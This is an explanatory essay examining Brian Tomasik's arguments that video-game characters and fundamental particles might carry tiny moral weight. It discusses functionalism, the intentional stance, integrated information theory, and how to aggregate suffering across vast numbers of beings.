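# Brian Tomasik on suffering in video-game characters and fundamental physics

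## What are the two essays, and what view of consciousness do they assume?

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, especially in beings whose suffering most people overlook or doubt. Two essays on his site, Reducing Suffering, extend that concern far beyond animals. *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* gives a tiny moral weight to non-player characters (NPCs), the figures in a game that the program controls; Tomasik mostly has enemies in mind. In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, he asks whether atoms and particles might also deserve a little weight, and whether they are so numerous that their combined weight would exceed that of everything else. Both essays rest on the same view of consciousness, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept much of either argument.

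Tomasik graduated from Swarthmore College in 2009 with a degree in computer science and worked until 2013 as a software engineer on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He then helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on long-run suffering now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. His site, "Essays on Reducing Suffering", dates from 2006 and holds well over a hundred pieces, nearly all his own. Their subjects range from charity evaluation to the case for replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and die there. His work on insects led him to write about game characters and electrons. *Brian Tomasik*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, says that he, perhaps more than anyone else, established wild animal welfare as a field.

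The game essay dates from 2014, though Tomasik kept revising it and cites work from 2017. The physics essay is harder to date. In it he describes changing his mind during 2014, and he cites a blog post from April 2018. In the summary he embraces a conclusion he once doubted, but in the preface he is still exploring an idea without committing to it, so the text probably reflects more than one stage of his thinking. In July 2026 the site's front page still listed both essays, and the newest interview on it was from 2022.

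*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014), a paper from the spring of 2014 that is more academic than the two essays, argues that programs which learn from numerical rewards and punishments already deserve a very small amount of moral consideration, because animal brains learn in a similar way. The paper also contains Tomasik's fullest case that consciousness comes in degrees, which both essays assume.

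### How he came to the view

Tomasik first encountered panpsychism, the view that mind is present in some form in all physical things, in the summer of 2006, when he read "Utilitarianism and interpersonal comparison" by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. In an email reply, which he reprints in the physics essay, he asked whether any chance that panpsychism is true might influence our calculations of expected utility. If every lump of matter above 1,000 cubic centimetres were conscious, there would be many orders of magnitude more consciousness in nonliving matter than in living things.

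He immediately saw two difficulties. A person is made of an enormous number of atoms but seems to have a single consciousness, which persists as the atoms are replaced. Also, nobody can tell whether a newly made asteroid would be happy or miserable, so perhaps the two possibilities cancel out when weighing the total happiness and suffering. He stopped there, and later suspected that he had done so because it was convenient.

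In 2009 a friend suggested to Tomasik that fairly simple, agent-like Python programs might have some moral significance. In an appendix to the game essay, he recalls reacting, "I don't care about silly Python scripts!" He says he kept thinking this way even after he rejected dualism, the doctrine that mind is something over and above matter. He still pictured the algorithms behind feeling as precise, confined to one place, and either present or absent. Tomasik thinks he held an ethical version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "Cartesian theater", the idea that the brain has a finish line where unconscious contents become conscious.

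Reading neuroscience gradually led him to doubt this picture. For a while he held that only reward, punishment, learning and consciousness matter, and that a game enemy's planning routines involve none of them. Then he began to doubt this narrower view too. According to global-workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other parts. By that standard, even a small program marginally qualifies as conscious if one routine passes its result to others and stores it. Reward varies in complexity, and its simplest form is just a number. He also realized that he would still care about an animal that never learned and acted entirely on inherited rules. By early 2014 he had begun to apply these ideas to video games.

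In the same year he adopted his own form of panpsychism. The 2006 email had described panpsychism as unlikely, one of a huge number of strange hypotheses that might conceivably be true. Now it seemed to him to follow from things he already believed.

### The Vox interview and the first reactions

The game essay reached a wide audience through an interview, *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral*, which Dylan Matthews published on Vox in April 2014. Matthews asked whether it is moral to kill non-player characters, and Tomasik's answer was much milder than the headline. He said it depends on how sophisticated they are and whether killing them corresponds to anything harmful. He considered a Goomba, the enemy in *Super Mario Bros.* that walks back and forth, comparable to a bouncing object, because it has no pronounced goals that death would thwart and no mechanism for avoiding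 death. A character that plans its moves to avoid being shot might matter marginally, he said.

Tomasik told Matthews that present-day game characters resemble animals about as closely as two dots and a smile resemble a detailed picture of a face. On this view, killing one character is not a big deal, but it begins to add up when tens of millions of players each kill thousands. Even so, Tomasik did not consider this one of the world's most pressing ethical problems.

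By 13 August 2014 readers had shared the interview 1,347 times on Facebook and 171 times on Twitter, and Tomasik collected responses in a feedback section at the end of the essay. Ezra Klein of Vox promised that the interview would change how people think about the shooting game *Call of Duty*. One Twitter user called it easily the most interesting thing they had read on the internet for a while. Another asked, "Has this guy ever...uh...written any code?" Tomasik had written code at Microsoft for four years. Within two days the conservative site Hot Air covered the interview in *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral* (2014), which drew 44 comments. Wesley J. Smith responded in *National Review* with "Don't Hurt the Insects!", which targeted a different part of Tomasik's outlook. The philosophers Marcus Arvan and Justin Weinberg wrote blog posts. The longest reddit thread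 had 116 comments, and many reddit users objected that game characters come back to life.

The most important reaction for this report is a tweet that "something must surely have gone wrong in the reasoning here". Its writer found the conclusion unbelievable and inferred a mistake without identifying one. Tomasik lists only one response to the physics essay, "Somebody think of the electrons!", from the futurist Anders Sandberg.

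### The premises the essays share

Tomasik starts from the claim that a mind consists only of simple physical operations. His 2014 paper supports this by attacking dualism. He asks why, if the mind were not the brain, a blow from a baseball bat would knock a person out rather than leave them awake and enjoying the experience. A dualist can reply that God set mind and matter running in step, or that consciousness accompanies brain events without affecting them. Either way, the nonphysical ingredient explains nothing, so Tomasik rejects it by Occam's razor, the rule against needless entities. The argument is quick, and many philosophers who feel its force will still reject his starting claim because they think experience poses a further problem.

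This goes with functionalism, the view that mental states consist in what a system does with its inputs, inner states and outputs, whatever its material. A well-known difficulty with functionalism is that it seems to attribute minds to too many things. Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine defined completely by a list of states and transition rules. A rock would then run any such program, given a suitable mapping from its physical states to the machine's states. Putnam took this as a refutation of functionalism. Ned Block warned that functionalists must either deny minds to beings that have them or attribute minds to things that don't.

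Tomasik accepts the generous option and calls himself a liberal functionalist in the physics essay. But he considers some mappings better than others. In the game essay, he gives less weight to "hopelessly contorted" interpretations and suggests that a morally relevant agent should be one that would have reacted differently if something different had happened to it.

If everything is physics, the word "conscious" cannot refer to a basic ingredient of the world. Tomasik thinks it refers to a loose cluster of processes, just as "life" or "table" refers to a loose cluster of things. His favourite comparison is with seeing faces. The brain has a face detector that responds strongly when all the features are present and weakly when a nose is missing, so people see faces in clouds and toast as well as in people and animals. He proposes that people have a similar "sentience classifier", which responds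 to features such as adaptive behaviour, learning, a brain and speech about an inner life. When it responds, they adopt a "phenomenal stance" and see the thing as a subject of experience. This is similar to what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which people predict what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and goals. On this view, there is no hidden fact about where consciousness begins, just as there is none about exactly when a plank on legs becomes a table.

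The 2014 paper illustrates this with two toy programs. Some people hold that self-reflection makes a mind conscious. One of the programs has a private variable named "mood", and it outputs "smile" if the variable is "happy" and "cry" if it is "sad". The program checks its own inner state, but Tomasik agrees that it is not conscious to any appreciable degree.

The second program is a robot modelled on the global-workspace theory. It has sensors for light, temperature and energy, and calculates how far the reward from each is from its historical average. It then broadcasts the most unusual of the three to the rest of its computations, adjusts its behaviour, and keeps a log that it can report from. This fits the outline of the theory. Most people would still deny that the robot feels anything, but Tomasik calls it marginally sentient.

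Tomasik explains such cases by Campbell's law, the observation that people can game any single measure. His remedy is to use many measures at once, so that a system that does well on only some of them counts as less conscious rather than unconscious. A critic could instead conclude that if a trivial robot satisfies a theory of consciousness, the theory is missing something. Tomasik replies that he sees no candidate for the missing piece. Each operation in a brain looks trivial on its own, and he doubts that one crucial step in building a mind contains everything that matters.

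Tomasik concludes from this that sentience, the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them, comes in degrees. He compares it to a symphony, which continues if one instrument drops out. He also argues that if consciousness had appeared all at once in evolution, two wholly unconscious parents must have had a fully conscious child, even though brains change very little in a generation. This is evidence against a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that everything has at least some sentience. Wings also evolved too gradually for anyone to name the first generation that had them, yet the remote ancestors of birds had no wings at all.

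Tomasik has no measurement of how far down the scale game characters fall, so he relies on impression. In the game essay, he writes that if a human being's sentience is a boulder, a present-day NPC's might be a grain of sand. In the 2014 paper, he suggests that, per update, a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a simple learning program, but adds that he is making the number up.

Tomasik's last and most unusual premise is that how much sentience to attribute to a system is partly a moral choice. If someone defines sentience by objective criteria, its degree is a factual matter. But most people use the word for whatever makes experience matter morally, and in that sense, he argues, asking how sentient a system is means nearly the same as asking how much to care about it. One person may care only about very human-like minds and another about many kinds of computation, and neither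 science nor logic fully settles who is right. Tomasik bases his own choice partly on empathy and partly on what he admits is an aesthetic liking for consistency.

This makes Tomasik's position hard to refute but also hard to make others accept. He can point to similarities between a person and a game character, but he cannot show that someone who finds them unimportant has made a factual error. Mike Johnson, who wants consciousness to be a definite physical fact, has criticized the view for this reason.

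### Panpsychism and "pan-everythingism"

Tomasik calls the result panpsychism, which he describes in the physics essay as "a moral attitude that we adopt toward physical processes", so in his sense it is neither true nor false. The word can mislead because panpsychists usually claim that all matter, even an electron, has some inner experience, whether or not anyone recognises it. David Chalmers came near this view when he suggested that if thermostats have experience, experience is probably everywhere. Tomasik denies that any such inner property exists, in electrons or in people.

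That also removes the puzzle from his 2006 email about why so many atoms make up only one consciousness. If there are no little inner lights, there is no need to explain how they merge. But he admits he has no good way to count overlapping systems when a whole and its parts both qualify.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, interviewed Tomasik in October 2016 while investigating which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), both men accept physicalism and functionalism, and both expect that no sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest. They disagree about whether anything has no consciousness at all.

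Tomasik pictures each concept as a region with a centre in a many-dimensional space. He measures how well a thing fits a concept by the inverse of its distance from that centre. Every distance is finite, so everything fits every concept at least slightly. A human might fit "conscious" at 99% and an electron at about 0.01%. Similarly, a turtle might fit "mammal" at 0.1%.

Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses concepts this way. "Furniture" has fuzzy edges, but an electron is not furniture to any degree. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel slight affection for sea slugs just because they are a finite distance away in concept-space. He suggested that Tomasik's view makes panpsychism an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

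In the physics essay, Tomasik grants that his approach makes everything slightly alive and slightly beautiful as well as slightly conscious, at least if those concepts are broad enough. He thinks suffering comes in degrees too, so he extends the same reasoning to suffering.

In the interview, Tomasik argued that remote cases start to count once somebody is maximising. An agent that wants as many tables as possible must decide whether an electron is a table to some minute extent, because enough electrons could then be worth more than one ordinary table. This shows why the difference between zero and almost zero can matter, but gives no reason to prefer almost zero. Measuring fit by inverse distance never gives zero, but a rule under which fit falls steadily to zero at a certain radius would allow for fuzzy edges equally well. By Tomasik's own last premise, the choice between such rules is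 not a factual one.

According to the notes, if Tomasik's scale fell steeply enough as complexity decreased, and he cut it off below some very small amount, his practical conclusions might match Muehlhauser's. He doesn't use such a cutoff, and he agrees that this makes no practical difference for a single electron, but he estimates that the universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> electrons.

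## Why would a video-game character matter at all?

On a scale with no cutoff, everything gets some weight, including a game's walls and falling rocks. So Tomasik's case for game characters in particular rests on the fact that some of them pursue goals, keep track of their own condition and act to protect it. He doesn't claim that they deserve more concern than other software. In his game essay on the Reducing Suffering website, he says he chose them as a fun and familiar example of how simple systems might have traces of sentience.

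The usual view is that video-game characters cannot be harmed. In November 2011 a reader of the site AskPhilosophers asked whether anyone has a duty to help a video-game character in need. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) answered that he saw no moral reason to, because such characters have no interests that being shot on screen could set back. Neely (2019) makes a similar argument in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, saying that nobody can harm or benefit a rock because it has no interests, and that game characters are like characters in dreams. For Neely, the morality of what a player does in a game ultimately depends on how it affects the player.

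### From transistors to hit points

Tomasik begins by arguing that a game character is real in a way that a film character isn't. A parent can tell a child that the blood in a film isn't real because the actor is unhurt, but a game enemy has no actor behind it. It consists of electrons in transistors, organised into logic gates, machine code, functions and finally a program, much as a person consists of atoms organised into molecules, cells and organs. Its surroundings are physical too. In *The Legend of Zelda*, certain electrical states stop the hero from moving forward, and the game's code determines which states count as a dungeon wall, though nothing inside the console has the shape of one.

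Neely grants in a footnote that a game is a state of a physical device, though ethics is rarely concerned with the bits. Both sides therefore agree that something real happens when an enemy dies, but they disagree about whether it can be bad for the enemy.

Tomasik argues that a video-game character can matter by pointing to how it is programmed. The shooter *Doom 3* has functions named KickObstacles, FaceEnemy and MoveToAttackPosition. In many role-playing games, characters have hit points, a number that falls with each injury until the character dies. Some characters act to protect their hit points. In *Pokémon*, for example, an opponent may spend a whole turn strengthening its defences. Even when a boss has no visible health bar and dies after three sword blows, the game keeps a hidden count of the blows. Tomasik treats these numbers as a crude level of welfare.

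Animals also face enemies, go around obstacles and protect themselves, but they use far more steps, body parts and control systems. Tomasik finds no difference in kind between what is in the animal and what is in the program, only a difference of degree. He concludes that people who care a lot about animals may have reason to care a tiny bit about the more elaborate game characters.

One of Tomasik's weaker examples is *Revenge of the Titans*, in which enemy drones choose which building to attack with a formula that includes damage and hit points, but the hit points are the building's. The example shows that injury can affect a choice, but not that a drone looks after itself. His conclusion also depends heavily on the view that consciousness comes in degrees. Someone who thinks sentience requires a certain level of organisation can accept everything he says about the code and still think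 game characters fall below that level.

Tomasik's view resembles one in environmental ethics. Paul Taylor held that every living organism is a "teleological centre of life" with a good of its own, whether or not it feels anything. On that view a plant can be harmed, so something without feelings may still have interests. Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own. Tomasik goes further and treats the difference between a goal with feeling and a goal without it as another matter of degree.

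### Goombas, Hammer Bros. and planning soldiers

Tomasik sorts game characters by sophistication using a distinction from Dennett. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts it from the beliefs and goals they attribute to the thing. A person playing chess against a computer takes the intentional stance, because assuming that the machine wants to win and knows the rules is much easier than tracing the currents in its circuits. Dennett also describes a design stance, in which someone predicts what a thing will do from what its maker built it to do.

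The physical stance is enough to describe the simplest characters. In *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, a 396-line teaching program, squirrels wander at random, and the player's squirrel eats smaller ones and is hurt by bigger ones. Tomasik compares them to colliding planets and asteroids. The physical stance is also enough for the Goomba, which turns around only when it hits an obstacle. Tomasik thinks a bouncing ball is arguably more complicated than a Goomba, because the ball also accelerates and loses energy to friction.

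The Hammer Bros. in the same game as the Goomba turn to face Mario, and they chase him if he waits long enough. With them, it starts to become useful to say that they know where Mario is and want to hit him.

The shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005) goes much further. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin 2006) explains that each character has a set of goals and a set of actions, and each action has preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. The program searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total weight that reaches the most important goal. Attacking requires a loaded weapon and reloading produces one, so a soldier with an empty gun reloads and then attacks.

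Orkin gives a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier patrols on foot and shoots. The assassin runs through the warehouse under a cloaking device, clings to a wall and drops down to lunge at the player. The rat has no attacking actions, so the planner finds no way for it to kill anyone, and it keeps patrolling. The planner also makes a new plan when one fails. If the player holds a door shut, a soldier tries to kick it open and then dives through a window.

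Tomasik considers such a planner close to a pure case of an intentional system, because its beliefs and desires are written out explicitly. The developers wanted the soldiers to "value their lives", in Orkin's words, so they gave the soldiers one goal to dodge when a gun is pointed at them and another to take cover.

But the names in the code can mislead. The planner also has a goal called Death, whose priority in Orkin's diagram is 100, while the priority of Work is 8. Once the player has shot a character who is sitting at a desk, the planner satisfies this goal by making the character slump over the desk. The goal is a way of choosing a suitable animation, so its high priority doesn't mean that the character wants to die more than anything else. Likewise, a goal named Dodge is evidence of concern for survival only if the code behind it does something like protecting the character, which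 it does.

Tomasik accepts that being easy to describe in terms of goals doesn't make something matter morally. Search engines, corporations and query optimisers (programs that choose how a database looks something up) all fit the intentional stance well. Anyone who counts goal-seeking as morally relevant should be ready to care slightly about them too. He also doesn't think that skill at reaching a goal is essential. A person's desire to discover the final theory of physics still counts even if they can't learn simple arithmetic.

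### A test for the intentional stance

The intentional stance threatens to apply to everything. A metal washer hanging on a string "tries" to reach the floor. Tomasik considers electrons as goal-seekers too, and he welcomes the philosopher John Searle's example of a stone that "wants" to fall, which Searle offered as an absurdity. Still, he thinks the stance suits some things better than others, and he tentatively suggests a way to tell when it is justified. The suggestion uses minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description. The intentional stance passes if

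(length of the model) + (length of the data described with the model's help) < (length of the raw data).

His example is a moose that walks to a river and drinks. Recording its path without any model means picking out one path from a huge number. If we suppose that the moose is thirsty and knows where the river is, most of those paths become unlikely, and we only have to record small deviations from the expected path. This may save more information than it takes to state the moose's beliefs and desires.

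Tomasik says he hadn't read most of the literature and that someone may have had the idea already. Dennett had published something very close to it in *Real Patterns* (1991). He considers a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, that form five black bars with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a description like "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few errors. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He wanted to show that beliefs could be real in this sense.

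Tomasik has three doubts about his test. First, the answer may depend on how one encodes the model and the data. Second, our ethical intuitions needn't follow an abstract criterion. Third, a complete map of the moose's neural connections might predict its behaviour so much better that it gives a shorter total description than explaining it by thirst does, and it is unclear what that would imply about the moose.

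That last doubt points to a flaw in the inequality, which compares the intentional description only with raw data. "It wants to keep walking" compresses a Goomba's movements very well, but so does "it reverses when it hits something". A useful test would compare the intentional description with a mechanical one like this.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They describe the triangle either as a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it, or as an agent that is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. They give each kind of description a starting probability of one half and update with Bayes' rule:

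P(agent, given the moves) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)

Each M is the probability that the agent descriptions, or the device descriptions, together give to the observed moves. More probable data have a shorter code, so comparing the two values of M is Tomasik's comparison of lengths, except that it uses the device descriptions in place of the raw data.

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a moving triangle is an agent rather than a device. When the triangle walks until it meets a wall and then turns, the probability that it is a device rounds to 1, even though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. A Goomba behaves almost the same way. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are over 900 to 1 that it is an agent. It also counts as an agent when it takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, which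 fits Tomasik's view that pursuing a goal clumsily still counts as pursuing it. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The Hammer Bros. probably belong there too.

None of this yields an objective measure. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows and assumes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise treats the stance as optional and allows many ways of interpreting one system as an agent. Tomasik can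 accept this, because he thinks goals are frames we impose on mechanical systems. But then no test could show that a reader who declines to take the stance towards a *F.E.A.R.* soldier is mistaken. Even if the soldier clearly passed a test, that would establish only that it is like an agent, and agency is at most one ingredient of sentience.

### Four objections

Critics of the essay often say that game characters lack the kind of self-monitoring that conscious experience requires. Tomasik responds with the psychologist Klaus Scherer's division of emotion into five components: evaluating events, regulating the body, preparing to act, expressing the reaction, and monitoring the whole process. Scherer identifies subjective feeling with the monitoring. Tomasik asks why only that component should matter, and compares this view to saying that only the manager of a team counts. He suspects that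 we favour monitoring because the parts of the brain responsible for reflection and speech have access to little else.

He also points to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If only the right half sees an object, the patient says she can't see it, because speech depends mostly on the left half. Yet the hand that the right half controls can reach for the object. It seems implausible that only the half that talks is conscious.

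The case is good evidence that a mind can be conscious of something without being able to report it. It is weaker evidence that monitoring is unnecessary, because the silent half is still half a human brain and may do plenty of its own monitoring. Tomasik says he has no settled opinion on this, but he allows that, for this reason, game characters might not matter very much on closer examination.

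Another objection is that game characters only act out being hurt, like an actor in a play who is "stabbed" by a sword that goes under his arm. Tomasik replies that a game enemy really does lose health, recoil and die. He agrees that some of what players see is a facade, such as a scripted scream with nothing in the program that resembles pain. *F.E.A.R.* has both facade and real behaviour. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, but the game has no mechanism for summoning any. Orkin calls the soldiers' conversation "smoke and mirrors", because the code selects their lines after it has selected their actions. Their dodging, however, comes from the planner's response to a threat.

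Tomasik distinguishes a running game from a video of it. He imagines two films that are identical in every pixel, one of a real and painful death and the other of an actor who is enjoying the scene. Replaying the same images can't amount to a trace of agony in one case and of pleasure in the other. A running game has counterfactual robustness, a feature Tomasik looks for in a morally relevant agent. If the player had missed, the enemy wouldn't have recoiled, whereas a recording shows the same thing whatever anyone does. This is a good reason to treat recordings and running programs differently. But the air station in the game *Crystal Caves*, which explodes if the player shoots it, also has this feature, so responding differently to different events can't be enough for suffering.

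Some Reddit users pointed out that game characters respawn. Tomasik replies that a dead person's atoms also end up in other living things, yet the death still matters. The comparison is poor, as he partly admits, because the game enemy comes back as itself and the dead person never does. A better answer is his remark that suffering, rather than death, is the main moral objection to video games. If a character can be hurt at all, returning unharmed doesn't change the fact that it was hurt before.

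The top commenter in the largest reddit thread defended players because the enemies attack them. The commenter argued that if an enemy's purpose is to stop the player, their rights conflict, and the game has its own way of settling that conflict. Tomasik replies that the player set up the fight, and that someone who builds a colosseum and hires a rival to fight to the death can't excuse the killing as self-defence.

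### Adding up tiny sufferers

Even if each character matters slightly, whether millions of them matter a lot depends on how we add up their suffering. Many people think no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture, so they ignore suffering below some threshold. If a game character's suffering is minute, it seems to fall below the threshold too. Tomasik isn't sure he accepts a threshold, but he argues that characters could count even if there is one.

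Let w be a being's moral weight, S the intensity of its suffering by its own standards, and T the threshold. Tomasik's rule is

total = the sum of w × S over all beings for which S > T.

The rival rule applies the threshold after the weighting:

total = the sum of w × S over all beings for which w × S > T.

Take a threshold of 10 and give a person a weight of 1 and a game character a weight of 0.000001.

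| Who suffers | Tomasik's rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 90 | 90 | 90 |
| One million game characters at 90 | 90 | 0 |
| One million people at 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each game character's weighted suffering is 0.00009. Under Tomasik's rule, the threshold of 10 applies to the unweighted figure, 90, so the million characters together count as much as one person in agony. Under the rival rule, the threshold applies to 0.00009, so the characters would add nothing even if there were a billion more of them. The pinpricks count for nothing under either rule. Without a threshold, both rules would give the same result.

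The choice between them depends on what the weight means. If a low weight means that a character feels only a little, its agony is like a pinprick and the rival rule makes sense. Tomasik denies that suffering has an absolute size. He thinks the weight expresses how much we care about such a simple mind, and that the suffering can still be extreme for the being concerned. A reader who wrote to him about insects suggested something similar. A shout presumably doesn't sound like a whisper to an insect, so its pain need not be fainter than ours. Tomasik distinguishes the intensity of an experience from its richness, meaning how much thought and processing goes with it.

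This makes the 90 as important as the weight, and the 90 is hard to justify. Tomasik's reason for it is that a character would trade almost anything to avoid being shot, if it were smart enough to make trades. But a smarter character would be a different one, and its preferences are weak evidence about the simple one. A *F.E.A.R.* soldier has something resembling a trade-off, since fleeing from danger can take priority over an order to advance, but a Goomba does not. Tomasik also defines S relative to a being's typical level of suffering, which is hard to apply to an enemy that typically appears for a few seconds and gets shot.

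Some people reject adding up suffering across individuals. C. S. Lewis wrote that there is no sum of suffering, because nobody suffers it. Tomasik answers that a total needn't be anyone's experience, since it only expresses how much we want to care. He also says that people who refuse to add across individuals usually do add across time. Otherwise they would have to prefer a hundred years of agony at intensity 99 to one minute at 100. This is a strong reply to Lewis, but it leaves open which entities to count. In the 2013 version of *SimCity*, each citizen is about as simple as a water molecule moving through a tree, and Tomasik thinks the city as a whole might be slightly sentient.

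### How much they matter now, and later

Tomasik ranks present-day game characters perhaps near plants, which also respond to their surroundings in mostly fixed ways, and says a few very elaborate ones might approach the simplest insects. Their numbers are also limited, because games run mainly while people play them, at roughly human speed and with only a couple of highly intelligent characters at a time. He counts the violence they face, which he considers almost unparalleled even in nature, as a reason for more concern, but he still doesn't rank them among the world's top problems.

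He expects this to change. He thinks designers will give characters richer thought and emotion over the coming decades, and that the number of games might grow by orders of magnitude, especially if people colonise space and run virtual worlds full of lifelike animals. In his 2014 paper, Tomasik also expected more video games to use programs that learn from reward. The University of Essex's *we might one day create virtual worlds* (2022) discusses future characters as intelligent as people, and whether we could ever switch off their world. That worry rests on far fewer philosophical assumptions than Tomasik's, since few people would deny that a mind equal to ours matters.

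By late 2026 the richer characters had begun to arrive. The programme for the AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) describes PUBG Ally, a teammate made by Krafton that talks and coordinates with players and is already in live use. The Atelico AI Engine, the subject of Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did*, gives characters memories. The change is uneven, though. Wood (2026) gathered the views of more than 30 developers in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, and Collins (2026) wrote in November, in *My firm is more interested in what AI can do*, that AI in gaming was still waiting for its *Toy Story* moment. So Tomasik was right that characters would become more sophisticated, but it is harder to judge whether they matter more by his standards. Fluent characters could be doing what the soldiers do in their radio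 chatter, on a larger scale, by talking about pain when there is no damage behind the words. Memory is more relevant, because it can let a character act differently later depending on how a player has treated it.

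## Could suffering in physics outweigh all other suffering?

Even with tens of millions of players, there are far fewer game characters than atoms. In his physics essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik asks what follows if the scale that gives a *F.E.A.R.* soldier a trace of moral weight extends down to protons and electrons. He offers several arguments, which he calls weak, for caring about these particles at all, and then multiplies that slight concern by the number of atoms in the universe.

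### Why give an atom any weight?

In one example, Tomasik compares a person touching a hot stove with two protons coming close together. A reflex pulls the hand away from the stove, and the protons' positive charges push them apart. Both events fit the abstract description "if a certain condition holds, withdraw." The reflex involves vastly more machinery, but Tomasik sees no point between the two at which a process becomes too simple to matter.

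Many people would reply that they don't care about the reflex either, because it is unconscious. Tomasik then adds the effects that usually follow in the brain, which spread information about the event more widely and so make it more conscious. He suggests that something similar could happen with the protons if their repulsion disturbed many neighbouring particles and left traces that physicists could later use to work out what had happened. But a brain also uses the signal to change later behaviour, so that a burned person avoids the stove next time. A proton repels the next proton exactly as before. A functionalist therefore has good reason to think the two cases differ in more than degree.

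Tomasik also points to theories of consciousness that apply very widely. One of the leading ones is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It equates the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity called Φ (phi). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Choose A's inputs at random, hold B's inputs fixed, and measure how much B's outputs vary. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

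Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is this sum for the division at which the two parts influence each other least, relative to the size of the smaller part. Φ is therefore high only if the two parts influence each other a lot however the system is divided. Thermostats and photodiodes have a small but nonzero Φ, and Tononi accepts that they are slightly conscious. Tomasik notes that the theory implies that even hydrogen ions have some consciousness.

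Aaronson's counterexample is a system that only multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, which is little more than the error-correcting arithmetic in a DVD player. The matrix is chosen so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. Yet the system's Φ equals half of its total information content. If n were about 10<sup>14</sup>, which existing computers could handle, its Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain.

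Tononi accepted the result and added that even a flat grid of XOR gates, simple circuits that output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. Aaronson replied in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that we have no independent measure of consciousness, so a theory has to get the clear cases right before anyone trusts it on the hard ones. Similarly, we would replace a new thermometer if it showed that boiling water is colder than ice.

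Tomasik agrees that the example suggests a flaw in IIT, though he says others could take it as a sign that consciousness is more abundant than we thought. The example counts less against Tomasik's view than against Tononi's, because Aaronson would accept a theory that made such systems slightly conscious. He objects that IIT can rate them as far more conscious than people. Still, a theory that ranks systems so badly is poor evidence that hydrogen ions are conscious at all.

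### From consciousness to suffering

A conscious atom would matter to someone who wants to reduce suffering only if it could also suffer. Tomasik argues that it could, mainly because he thinks "suffering" and "happiness" are graded concepts, like "consciousness", with no definite point at which they stop applying.

He also looks for something in physics that resembles suffering. If nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, just means noticing and avoiding something, then electrons do it very crudely. One electron receives information about another through the particles that carry the electromagnetic force and moves away.

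This argument is much less convincing than the corresponding one about game characters. A soldier in a game who dodges a bullet avoids losing health, but an electron loses nothing by being near another electron. The analogy also leaves unclear which events are bad. If repulsion is suffering, then attraction, such as that between an electron and a proton, might be pleasure. Tomasik also offers a reading on which any net force shows that a particle is dissatisfied with its present state, so attraction would be suffering too. The physics is the same on both readings, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

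### Counting the atoms

Let w be the moral weight of one hydrogen atom, with a person's weight set at 1. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> hydrogen atoms, and Tomasik rounds the human population to 10<sup>10</sup>. The two totals are equal when

10<sup>80</sup> × w = 10<sup>10</sup>, so w = 10<sup>−70</sup>.

If an atom matters more than 10<sup>−70</sup> times as much as a person, atoms collectively matter more than humanity. Tomasik notes that the comparison must be adjusted for how much each being suffers, since a person in agony counts for far more than a person with an itch. But a threshold of 10<sup>−70</sup> is low enough to allow for a very large adjustment. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, he suggested that an electron might fit the concept "conscious" at about 0.01%. If an atom's moral weight were also 0.01% of a person's, atoms would outweigh people by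 a factor of 10<sup>70</sup> × 0.0001, or 10<sup>66</sup>.

The result depends much more on the size of the universe than on what people are made of. A human body contains about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms, so a person's atoms would together outweigh the person only if each had a moral weight above roughly 10<sup>−28</sup> of the person's. If each atom's weight is between 10<sup>−70</sup> and 10<sup>−28</sup> of a person's, the atoms of the universe together matter more than all people, even though each person matters more than their own atoms.

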